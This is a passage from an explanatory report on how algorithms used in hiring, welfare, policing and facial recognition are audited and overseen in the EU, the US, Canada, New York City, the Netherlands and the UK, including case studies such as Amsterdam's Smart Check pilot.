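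The same delay applies to the Act's fundamental-rights impact assessment. Before first using most kinds of stand-alone high-risk system, a public body or a private company that provides public services must describe who could be harmed and how, which people will oversee the system, and what the organization will do if something goes wrong. The organization writes the assessment and notifies a regulator, but it doesn't have to wait for approval.

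Since February 2025, police have faced a much stricter check when they want to identify people live in public places, for instance with facial recognition. They may do so only for a few purposes, such as finding an abducted person or preventing an imminent terrorist attack. A court or an independent authority must authorise each use in advance, after deciding that it is necessary and proportionate. In an emergency, the police can start without authorisation and apply within 24 hours, but they must stop and delete the data if the request is refused. The court or authority rules on the purpose of each use, which cannot be judged by testing the software's accuracy.

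### Federal rules in the United States and Canada

In April 2025, the White House budget office set conditions for US federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI in memorandum M-25-21. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment, and someone in the agency who did not develop the system must review the assessment. If the agency can't meet the requirements, it must stop using the system.

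But the agency does the check itself, and its chief AI officer may waive a requirement for a particular system after finding in writing that meeting it would increase the overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. The agency reports its waivers to the budget office and publishes a summary.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to get outside review of higher-impact systems. A department answers a questionnaire, and the score places the system at one of four impact levels. Level I systems need no peer review. Levels II and III need review by at least one qualified expert, who may come from another public body, a university, a non-profit or a contractor, and level IV needs two. Publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal also meets the requirement. The department must publish the review or a plain-language summary before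 launch. A critical review doesn't block the system, but a level IV system also needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

| Use | Check | Who does it | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: welfare, hiring or policing software | Conformity assessment | Supplier | Supplier must fix the system before selling it |
| EU: biometrics where the supplier has not fully applied EU standards | Conformity assessment | Notified body or regulator | No certificate, so no sale |
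| EU: live biometric identification by police | Authorisation of each use | Court or independent authority | Police may not proceed |
| US federal agencies: high-impact AI | Testing and impact assessment | Agency | Agency decides whether to accept the risk |
| Canadian departments: levels II to IV | Peer review | One or two experts | Department must publish the review |
| New York City: hiring tools | Yearly bias audit | Auditor hired by the employer | Employer must publish the result |

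Most of these laws also let the organisation decide, at least at first, which category its system belongs to, as Dutch agencies do with their algorithms. An EU supplier may conclude that its system poses no significant risk even though the system's use is on the Act's list. It then has to document its reasoning, register the system in an EU database, and show the reasoning to a regulator on request. New York employers don't have to keep any such record.

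### How New York measures bias

In 2021 New York City became the first place to pass a law requiring independent audits of commercial AI. New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". Since July 2023, an employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions in the city only if an auditor has examined the tool within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

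The audit's main figure is the impact ratio, calculated by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the ratio for women is 0.8 (40% divided by 50%). US employment regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule.

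Now suppose another 50 people applied without stating their sex. The auditor leaves them out and reports a ratio of 0.8. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, it advanced 40 of 150 women and the true ratio is 0.53. If all 50 were women and the tool advanced them, it advanced 90 of 150 women and the true ratio is 1.2.

Many tools give applicants a score instead of a yes or no. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above it, the published ratio is 1. The published ratio stays at 1 even if the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants and 15 of them are men. At that cut-off, 5% of women and 15% of men get interviews, so the ratio for women is 0.33.

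The law does not require auditors to examine age, disability or pregnancy, or to check whether the tool picks good workers. Auditors can also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which often excludes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants.

The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 can keep using the tool under this law if it publishes the figure. In the expected-value model, an audit has value only if some result would change a decision. Here the change has to come from applicants who avoid the employer, or from regulators and lawyers who use the published figures under other discrimination laws.

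### Why a missing audit proves so little

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) tested whether applicants could find the audits. In late 2023, a few months after the law took effect, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. The researchers checked the students' findings and asked employers for corrections. Only 18 employers had posted an audit report, and 13 had posted a notice about their tools. None of the reports explained enough to help an applicant decide whether to apply.

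These figures don't establish a compliance rate, because nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 391 employers the law covered. The rate would be about 5% if the law covered all of them and 100% if it covered only the 18 that posted an audit. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

Whether New York City's law requires an audit depends on how an employer uses the tool. The law applies if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a human conclusion. Suppose two employers buy the same scoring software. The one that gives the score half the weight and splits the rest between experience and an interview needs an audit, but the one that gives all three equal weight does not. An applicant can't see the weights and has no formal way to challenge the employer's description of them.

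An employer without a posted audit may therefore not use such a tool, or may have decided that the law does not cover its tool. It may also be unaware of the law, still be looking for an auditor, or have put the report somewhere hard to find. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs. The law may have caused that change, which a count of audits would not show.

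Several auditors told researchers that some of their clients had paid for an audit and then not published it. A published ratio below 0.8 can become evidence in a discrimination case, while the maximum fine for one violation, continued for a year, is $547,500. If the employer had a 1% chance of being caught, the expected fine would be at most $5,475. Wright and colleagues suggest that a company's lawyers may consider it safer not to publish. They know of one employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8, though they couldn't establish why.

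### What the published audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer, and by November 2024 they had collected 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool for one kind of position. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report found that over 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so this gap doesn't measure non-compliance either.

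At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. Wright and colleagues had found only 9 such ratios out of 386. The two results are more compatible than they look, because each audit reports many ratios. The 386 ratios came from 13 different reports, about 30 each. If every ratio had an independent 9-in-386 chance of being low, about half of all sets of 30 would contain at least one low ratio. The number of low ratios in an audit therefore depends partly on how many groups the auditor compares, and small groups produce extreme ratios by chance.

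Missing data are a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could change the results, using the same method as in the example of the 50 unknown applicants. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. That case is unlikely because it assigns every unknown applicant to whichever group is being tested. When they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

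The EU has tried to make this kind of gap easier to fill. Suppliers could already process sensitive data such as ethnicity where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and the EU's 2026 amendment gives operators of high-risk systems the same permission.

Some of the New York audits may have had no connection with real hiring. The law allows an auditor to use "test data" when there are too few real applicants, and 16% of the reports did so. In at least one case, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. In another, the test data gave every group the same selection rate. Such an audit will tend to show no bias whatever the tool does, as with Narayanan's point about software that scores people at random.

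Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, but auditors could pool records from several employers. Readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report, and some employers' reports contained identical results. An employer that sets a higher cut-off than the others in the pool could have a much larger gap between groups than the published gap.

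The reports also contained mistakes. An impact ratio divides a group's rate by the highest group's rate, so it can't exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits had at least one that did. Some selection rates didn't match the numbers in the same table. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on anything.

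### What auditors told researchers

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 17 experts and practitioners, mostly about the practical side of these audits. The calculations are easy, but the data is hard to get because the law binds employers, while the tool's supplier often holds the records. Some suppliers refused to release them or pointed to confidentiality agreements. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive" to get the necessary data.

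The same auditor said the city's guidance on choosing data was so loose that a dishonest auditor could easily pick rows that would "give stellar results". Others reported that auditors guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, although the city's rules forbid it. One client had no data on sex and assumed an even split because the national population is about half female.

The interviewees also disagreed about what makes an auditor independent. Some employers had another department do the audit and called it independent. Many auditors worked for companies they already knew, and some also sold them advice, which paid better than the audits. After the Enron scandal, US law barred auditors of listed companies from selling their clients certain other services. Several auditors defended working closely with clients, saying it gave them better data and so made the audit better. Independence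 and access conflict here too, and New York City's law does little to resolve this because it gives auditors no right to the supplier's data.

A few interviewees saw benefits that impact ratios don't measure. They said some clients had documented their AI systems in one place for the first time, or had begun to discuss how they used AI. One auditor compared the law to the first pancake of a batch, which turns out badly but has to be made. These impressions come from people who sell audits, and some auditors with published reports declined to take part.

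### How the city enforced the law

New York State's Comptroller, its elected financial watchdog, examined the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the findings in December 2025. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and whether the results were public. Both work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits.

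The Comptroller's review is the closest New York has come to Gujarat's rechecks, though staff reviewed the companies' compliance and did not retest the tools. The 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had published audits. Publishing an audit therefore made an employer much more likely to be reviewed, which gives employers another reason not to publish.

The city relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law, and its complaint system barely worked. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the responsible department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. The low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that applicants had no grounds for complaint. The Comptroller found that the department could also investigate on its own initiative but rarely did, although Wright and colleagues believed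 that the law gave it no such power.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it lacked resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to route complaints properly and consult the city's technology office. It refused to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had already found.

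There is little sign of change in 2026. The department's new leadership focused first on hidden fees and subscription traps, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026). The city council passed *Local Law 25 of 2026*, which orders a study of how automated employment tools affect workers. In August, City & State (2026) reported that the city government still depends on its own agencies to say which AI tools they use.

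### What an audit of a whole hiring process found

An audit from Barcelona shows what New York's method can miss. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examined a job-placement service run by Barcelona Activa, the city's development agency. Employers send in vacancies, and the agency's staff search TalentClue, a commercial platform, review the profiles it returns and send the employer a shortlist. The data covered about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings from September 2017 to September 2022.

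The overall result looks fair. Women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired. Leaving out the few non-binary candidates, that gives women an impact ratio of about 0.93. The shortlists look different once they are broken down by type of job:

| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
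| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

Women did as well as men for low-paid and part-time work but worse for better-paid and full-time work. An average over all jobs can hide this because it counts a place on the shortlist for a part-time job the same as one for a full-time job. The staff also matched women to vacancies with minimum salaries that were on average €1,147 lower than those for men. Women's vacancies paid less in 15 of 20 sectors, so the choice of sector doesn't explain the whole gap.

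People aged 55 and over made up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force but were absent from the records, a failure that comparing the candidates in the data would not reveal. They may never have registered, the service may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them when preparing the data. Staff can filter candidates by age and sex on the platform, but nobody recorded when they used those filters.

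Galdón-Clavell argues that an audit of the kind New York requires would have cleared this system. This slightly overstates the case, because New York's ratio can measure shortlisting as well as hiring. But the law would not have required the auditor to separate full-time from part-time jobs or compare salaries. The hiring figure is weak evidence, because Barcelona Activa does not systematically collect data on what happens after it sends out a shortlist.

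The audit can't show who or what caused the gaps. It had no data on candidates' skills or experience, sex was missing from 24% of records, and TalentClue's supplier did not reveal how the platform ranks people. Galdón-Clavell rules out candidates' preferences as a cause of the full-time gap because staff choose the matches, but staff may well have considered what candidates wanted. She also describes the 391 employers in Wright and colleagues' study as "covered" by New York's law, though that study could not establish that they were.

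The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022, while both rates roughly halved. Nobody documented a change to the software that would explain this. A single audit would have produced very different results depending on the year, so an operator needs to keep measuring. Galdón-Clavell, who works for the audit company Eticas, recommends continuous monitoring. Companies like hers could sell that service, but her figures support the recommendation.

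### Who checks the auditors

Local Law 144 requires auditors to be independent but not to hold a licence or pass a test. The EU is stricter with notified bodies, which a national authority must assess and approve, but most stand-alone high-risk systems will never go to one. An international standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets impartiality rules for bodies that certify how an organisation manages its AI. Such a certificate covers the organisation's management, so it can't show that a particular hiring tool is fair.

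In its *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap* (2025), the UK government considered accrediting audit firms but judged it too early because the standards needed to assess them were still immature. It chose to start with individual auditors. A group of interested organisations would draw up a voluntary code of ethics and a list of the skills auditors need, as a step towards professional certification or registration. The government also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

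Training has made inspectors in other fields more consistent, but Gujarat's certified auditors still missed most violations. The roadmap may therefore help honest auditors agree but do little about auditors who want to please a client.

Guidance on independence also remains vague. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) points out that a 2026 UK toolkit for managing AI risk in the public sector calls for testing by people "independent from the AI project team" without defining how independent they must be. Under that wording, a colleague from another team in the same organization might qualify.

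Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading an auditor's independence from 0 to 3. An auditor who reviews their own work gets 0, a second team under the same managers gets 1, and a separate organisation that the auditee pays gets 2. An auditor gets 3 only if someone other than the auditee appoints and pays them and they have enforceable rights of access. The evidence is graded separately, by how hard it would be for the auditee or others to falsify, and the audit's overall grade is the lowest it receives. Ghanem and Al-Bander designed the scheme for AI agents, which act with little supervision. Under it, a New York hiring audit by an outside firm would get 2 for independence but probably no more than 1 for evidence, and a better-qualified auditor would not raise the evidence grade because the supplier or employer would still control the records.

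They also grade whether the auditor's tools share components with the system under audit. This matters because auditors increasingly use AI themselves, and two systems built on the same model tend to miss the same faults. If n auditors' misses have a correlation of ρ, together they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent auditors. With a correlation of 0.5, three auditors are worth 1.5 and ten are worth about 1.8, and no number of them is worth more than 2. A regulator that accredits many firms may therefore get few independent opinions if all of them use the same AI model to do the work.

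## Dutch government algorithms under outside scrutiny

What follows an audit is easier to trace in the Netherlands than in New York, where it is rarely possible to find out what an employer did after a hiring tool was audited. Dutch auditors, regulators, courts and journalists have examined algorithms that the government was already using, and ministers and city officials then had to explain in public how they would respond to the findings.

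Much of this scrutiny follows from the childcare benefits scandal. From 2013 the national benefits office used a risk model to choose which applications its staff checked by hand. Over six years, officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The accusations put families in debt, and the government resigned in 2021. By then the office had switched off the model and the data protection authority had found its use of nationality discriminatory, according to *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), a report by the Algemene Rekenkamer, the Netherlands Court of Audit.

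A court ruled that SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud, broke human rights and privacy law (DutchNews.nl, *Government’s fraud algorithm SyRI breaks human rights, privacy law*, 2020), and the government had to stop using it. The data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, set up a directorate to look for risks from algorithms in every sector. *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026) reports that students with a non-European migration background were over-represented among those checked by the student grants agency.

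### The Court of Audit tests nine algorithms

The Court of Audit can't switch anything off. It makes recommendations to ministers and parliament. In 2021 it noticed that the government had no common list of basic requirements for algorithms, so it wrote one with the help of many government organisations. The next year it applied the list to nine algorithms, as the Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) explains. The main requirements were:

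- Governance: the organisation has recorded who is responsible, weighed the risks, made agreements with any outside supplier, and monitors how the algorithm performs.
- Model and data: it checks both for bias.
- Privacy: it has assessed the privacy risks, collects no more data than it needs and has a privacy policy.
- IT management: it controls who can open or change the algorithm, and it keeps back-ups.

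An algorithm failed if a high risk remained on even one of the main points.

| What the algorithm does | Operator | Result | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps assess medical fitness to drive | Driver testing office | Pass | |
| Matches traffic fines to vehicle owners | Fines collection agency | Pass | |
| Sends municipalities signals for checking welfare payments | Benefits intelligence agency | Pass | |
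| Scores applications for COVID-19 business support | Enterprise agency | Fail | IT management |
| Helps decide on rent allowance | Benefits office | Fail | IT management |
| Helps assess state pension applications | Social insurance bank | Fail | IT management |
| Judges the quality of passport photos | Identity data office | Fail | No clear agreements with the supplier, no privacy assessment |
| Searches whether a foreign national is already registered | Migration directorate | Fail | No clear agreements with the supplier |
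| Forecasts where and when crime will occur | Police | Fail | No bias check, no privacy assessment, unnecessary data |

The passport office had bought its algorithm under a contract with too little detail about how the algorithm should work. The office could no longer check whether the software still worked properly, so even the operator had only black-box access. A public body that wants an outside audit later should therefore agree on the auditor's access before it signs the contract.

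The Court picked systems that affected many people and that it thought most likely to have problems, so the six failures don't show that two-thirds of all Dutch government algorithms are unsafe. It examined whether organisations had controlled the risks and did not measure how often each algorithm harmed anyone, so a fail meant that a safeguard was missing. The Court took the three passes, where the safeguards were in place, as proof that responsible use is possible. All three were technically simple systems, such as decision trees and data matching, while the two complex ones, for photos and for crime, both failed.

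The Algemene Rekenkamer also warned that switching off an algorithm has drawbacks. The social insurance bank had tested a tool to detect misuse of personal care budgets, with promising results. The minister halted it because a national rollout needed a change in the law, and staff went back to laborious manual checks and had fewer warnings of abuse.

### What ended the police's crime forecasts

The police algorithm in the audit was the Crime Anticipation System (CAS). According to its entry in the Algorithm Register, CAS divided each police team's area into squares of 125 by 125 metres. For each square, it counted how many crimes of a certain type had occurred in or around it during a 12-week period, and how many known suspects of that type of crime lived nearby. It then used logistic regression, a standard formula for estimating probabilities, to turn these counts into the chance that another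 such crime would happen soon. Officers saw the riskiest squares on a map and could patrol them more.

Earlier versions had also used the number of one-parent households, benefit recipients and "non-Western immigrants" in an area, according to VICE (2020). Even without these, the number of known suspects depends partly on whom the police have suspected before, so the police had good reason to check the forecasts for bias, but at the time of the audit they did not.

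The state secretary for digitisation told the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2022) that the organisations had begun to work on its findings, but the Court called the response of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying". Later that year, in answers published by the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2022), the government objected that the Court had judged the police by the general EU privacy law when a separate law on police data applied. This objection may weaken the privacy findings, but it does not answer the complaint about bias, because whether anyone had looked for bias doesn't depend on which privacy law applies.

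CAS stayed in use, and in June 2024 the Algorithm Register listed it as active, now with a human rights impact assessment. The police phased it out from 1 December 2025, after their own evaluation. This became widely known only on 24 February 2026, when the newspaper NRC reported that the police had dropped it "quietly". El Abassi (2026) noted the report in his questions to the minister, *Vragen van het lid El Abassi (DENK) aan de minister van Justitie*.

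The audit probably did not directly cause the police to drop CAS, since they kept it for another three and a half years. In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het artikel ‘Politie stapte in stilte af van algoritme’*, the justice minister, van Weel (2026), gave parliament a different explanation and did not mention the Court. He said the police had begun to review their algorithms more strictly on legal, technical and ethical grounds about 18 months earlier. By his account, CAS no longer met the standards, its practical value was unclear, and repairing it would have taken more effort than it was worth.

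The audit may still have had some influence. The police stopped using neighbourhood statistics in CAS after 2022, the year of the audit, and the internal reviews they later introduced resemble what the Court asked for. But van Weel links the changes to CAS over the years partly to concerns from human rights organisations such as Amnesty International, so the audit was at most a partial cause.

He also told parliament that the police had received no indications of actual discrimination. That is weak evidence that the system was fair, because it ran for years without a bias check and residents can't tell when a forecast has sent a patrol to their street. Doubt about the system's usefulness proved decisive. The police gave the same reason for withdrawing a tool that predicted who would become violent, according to NL Times' *Police no longer use algorithm that predicts who will become violent*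 (2023). An auditor who examines only fairness may therefore miss the question most likely to change the operator's mind.

### How much the government knows about its own AI

The nine algorithms were a small selection. In 2024 the Court asked 70 government organisations what AI they used or had used, and they named 433 systems, 167 of them still experimental. Only 5% of the systems were in the public Algorithm Register. The organisations had not weighed the benefits against the risks for more than half of the systems. For 35% of those in use, they did not know whether the system was meeting expectations, in some cases because nobody had set a goal beforehand.

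The Netherlands Court of Audit also found that organisations have an incentive to classify their systems as low-risk, because a high-risk label brings extra duties under EU law. The organisations rated most of the 433 systems "minimal risk". Many probably are, since about two-thirds mainly support internal work such as turning speech into text. But all these figures come from the organisations themselves, so the survey can't show how many systems they misclassified. An outside party would have to check the classifications before any audit could rely on them.

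NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026) reports that Dutch probation services use a tool called OxRec about 44,000 times a year to advise judges and prosecutors on the risk of reoffending. In February 2026 the justice inspectorate reported that somebody had swapped formulas in one of the services' algorithms, so it had never predicted the risk accurately. The inspectorate calculated that about a quarter of the recommendations had misjudged the risk (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services*, 2026), which would be some 11,000 people at 44,000 uses a year. Someone with access to the formulas could find this error by checking them, without a theory of fairness.

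### How journalists opened Rotterdam's risk score

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used an algorithm built by the consultancy Accenture to score people on welfare for their risk of fraud. In one investigation, inspectors searched a mother's laundry, counted the toothbrushes and asked her intimate questions in front of her children. An official review later upheld her complaint, the Pulitzer Center reports. The review could address the inspectors' conduct, but people had almost no way to challenge their selection by the algorithm.

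Reporters from Lighthouse Reports and *Wired* spent nearly two years trying to obtain such a system. They sent freedom of information requests to governments across Europe, but only Rotterdam handed over the model file, after a year of negotiation. Feathers recounts in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* how they got the training data by luck, when officials sent them charts without realising that the underlying records were embedded in the code. The reporters then had the data, the model and the code, which is more than most contracted auditors get.

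A tester who has the model can enter details for an invented person, note the risk score, change one answer and run the model again. The training data help the tester choose realistic answers. The reporters invented two people, "Sara", a single mother, and "Yusef", who was born outside the Netherlands, to show how their circumstances affected their scores. Some inputs were caseworkers' opinions. According to the Pulitzer Center, Sara's file contains a remark that her clothing, make-up or hairstyle is unsuitable for a job application.

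The reporters found that the algorithm was biased against women, parents, people whose first language was not Dutch and other vulnerable groups. A test with invented people shows what raises a score, but not how many real people the city investigated without good reason.

By Feathers's account, Rotterdam stopped using the system two years before the 2023 exposé that the Pulitzer Center credits with forcing its suspension. Rotterdam's own audit office had investigated the matter before the journalists did, and its work led to press reports of biased results in 2021, according to the Algemene Rekenkamer. The audit office is therefore more likely than the journalists to have prompted the city to stop, though the timing alone doesn't prove it. The journalists added a detailed public explanation of how the algorithm treated people. It came six years after the city began using the algorithm, too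 late to help anyone already selected.

### Amsterdam tries to build a fair system

Amsterdam's officials knew about these failures when they began designing Smart Check in 2019. Caseworkers already decided which welfare applications to send to investigators, and more than half of the investigations found no wrongdoing. The city hoped software would send fewer people to investigators and find more real errors among them. The city projected that this would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

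The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 characteristics of each applicant, including the number of addresses on file. They left out gender, nationality and age, along with postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how each characteristic contributes to a score.

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all gave their approval. Sennay Ghebreab, who directs a university AI laboratory that the city says it consulted, points out that if caseworkers had made more mistakes about one ethnic group in the past, the model could learn those mistakes as if they were facts.

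The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates, objected from the start, when officials presented the plan to it in autumn 2021. The developers responded to its comments by using fewer characteristics and dropping age, but the council withdrew from the discussions after six months. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. It argued that screening everyone was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The project manager, Paul de Koning, thought there was "too much emotion" in the council for it ever to agree.

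For its bias test, the city decided that people who had done nothing wrong should be equally likely to be flagged, whatever their group. The first version failed in May 2022. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Removing nationality from the inputs had not prevented the nationality bias, presumably because other characteristics correlated with it. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few operators do, and found that they, by contrast, were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women.

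The developers then reweighted the training data, which came from records of past investigations. They gave less weight to applicants with a non-Western nationality who had made significant errors, and more to comparable Western applicants. This made the model less likely to associate the first group's characteristics with errors. Afterwards it wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants equally often, which the reporters confirmed using the city's data. In internal tests, it was also 20% more accurate than the caseworkers.

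Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned officials in writing that equal treatment of migrants on average could hide unequal treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in certain neighbourhoods.

### The pilot and the decision to stop

City councillors learned about Smart Check only in March 2023, shortly before it went live. Before the pilot ended, the city stated in the Algorithm Register that Smart Check judged applications better than staff did and treated groups more equally on almost every sensitive characteristic. The city also wrote there that it had relied on the Court of Audit's requirements and on privacy and human rights assessments.

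The pilot ran from April to July 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 real applications. A caseworker reviewed each application that the software scored. If the software flagged someone, an enforcement officer had to agree that the case deserved investigation. A second officer then investigated, and a third employee made the final decision.

| | Tests before launch | Live pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Number of flags | Fewer than caseworkers (the aim) | More than intended |
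| Choosing the right cases | 20% better than caseworkers | No better than caseworkers |
| Wrong flags by nationality | Equal after reweighting | More for Dutch applicants |
| Wrong flags by sex | More for men, in the first version | More for women |

The reporters later found another gap. The model was also more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, which the city had not tested.

De Koning and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. He later said he would have found it hard to defend a model with so much bias, and that other parties would have been right to criticise him. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

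It is unclear why the early tests misled the city. One plausible reason is that the 3,400 training cases were people whom caseworkers had already found suspicious, whereas the pilot also scored ordinary applicants. The reweighting may also have overcorrected when the mix of applicants changed, although that would not easily explain the new bias against women. Part of the reversal may be chance. If 3% of applications are fraudulent, the pilot contained only about 48 fraudulent ones. The software also looked for other serious errors, but few cases remain in each group once they are divided by nationality, sex and family.

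### What makes a pilot a useful check

A pilot can be worthwhile even when an audit alone can't justify full deployment. In the expected-value model, after the welfare city's system passes the lax firm's audit, there is still a 22% chance that it is unacceptable, and full deployment is worth −0.67. Suppose the city first tries the software on a tenth of its applicants, and the trial separates good systems from bad ones as well as the strict firm does. The trial is worth about −0.07. If the city expands only after a good result, the remaining nine-tenths are worth about +1.06, so the whole plan is worth about +0.99. If the city would expand regardless of the result, the plan is worth −0.67, the same as full deployment without a trial.

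What happens after a pilot depends on whether someone is prepared to stop the project. In Amsterdam, the people who had built the model wanted to continue, but an official who had to answer to the city council overruled them. The city had also decided beforehand to judge the model on whether it was free of bias and whether it outperformed caseworkers, which made a poor result harder to explain away. An unaccountable operator could run the same pilot, see the same figures and continue anyway.

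A pilot is still an experiment on people. Some of the 1,600 applicants may have been investigated because of a wrong flag, though officers reduced that risk by checking each flag. A safer first step is to score applications without showing anyone the scores, then compare them with what caseworkers find. This avoids harm from the software's flags, but it doesn't show how staff would react to them or what errors the software makes in cases that nobody investigates.

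The people involved disagree about what Amsterdam achieved. De Koning saw the city's approach as scientific because it would find out whether the software worked before committing to it. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, now rules out using AI to judge applications and says it may have been a mistake to begin with such a complicated system. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council was not surprised, since a discriminatory computer was one of her group's fears. The councillor Elisabeth IJmker asked what else the money could have paid for, such as more staff to talk to residents in person. De Zwart thinks the city should have looked for people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply. Amnesty International wants a ban on all risk profiling by governments, as van Trigt reported in *Amnesty International* (2026).

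Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, objects that stopping it was also a choice. The city went back to relying on caseworkers, who wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals more often, according to its own analysis. Van der Vliet agrees that the old process discriminates and says her group had always said so. Amsterdam promised a report on its caseworkers' biases but had postponed it several times by June 2025, when the reporters published their account.

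## Police facial recognition in the United Kingdom

British police began using live facial recognition on the streets years before most of the outside checks took place, whereas Amsterdam ran a pilot before deciding whether to adopt its software. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, investigated the technology in 2019 and dates the first use by London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) to the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2016 (ICO, 2019). At least 13 forces had used it by early 2026, according to Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*.

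### How a camera leads to a police stop

Before each deployment, officers compile a watchlist, a set of photographs of people they are looking for. The software converts each photograph into a list of numbers that describes the face. Cameras, often mounted on a van, film people walking past. The software converts each passing face in the same way and scores how closely it resembles every face on the watchlist. If a score exceeds the match threshold, the software sends an alert with both pictures to officers nearby, and one of them decides whether to stop the person. A higher threshold produces fewer false alerts but misses more wanted people.

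Police also use two related methods. In retrospective facial recognition, they compare a picture from a crime scene or doorbell camera with a database of stored images. In operator-initiated facial recognition, an officer photographs someone in the street with a handheld device and checks the face immediately.

False alerts can be common even when the error rate is tiny, because nearly everyone who passes the camera is not on the watchlist. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* gives results for Corsight's software from the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute. With 18,000 photographs on the watchlist, the software found 89% of the people on it and raised a false alert for 1 in 5,700 of those who were not. With 1,800 photographs, it still found 89%, and the false alert rate fell to 1 in 57,000. Both rates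 equal about one false match per 100 million comparisons between a passing face and a photograph.

Now suppose 100,000 people walk past the camera. The numbers of wanted people in the crowd are invented.

| Watchlist | Wanted people in the crowd | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18,000 people | 20 | 17.8 | 17.5 | 50% |
| 1,800 of them, picked at random | 2 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 50% |
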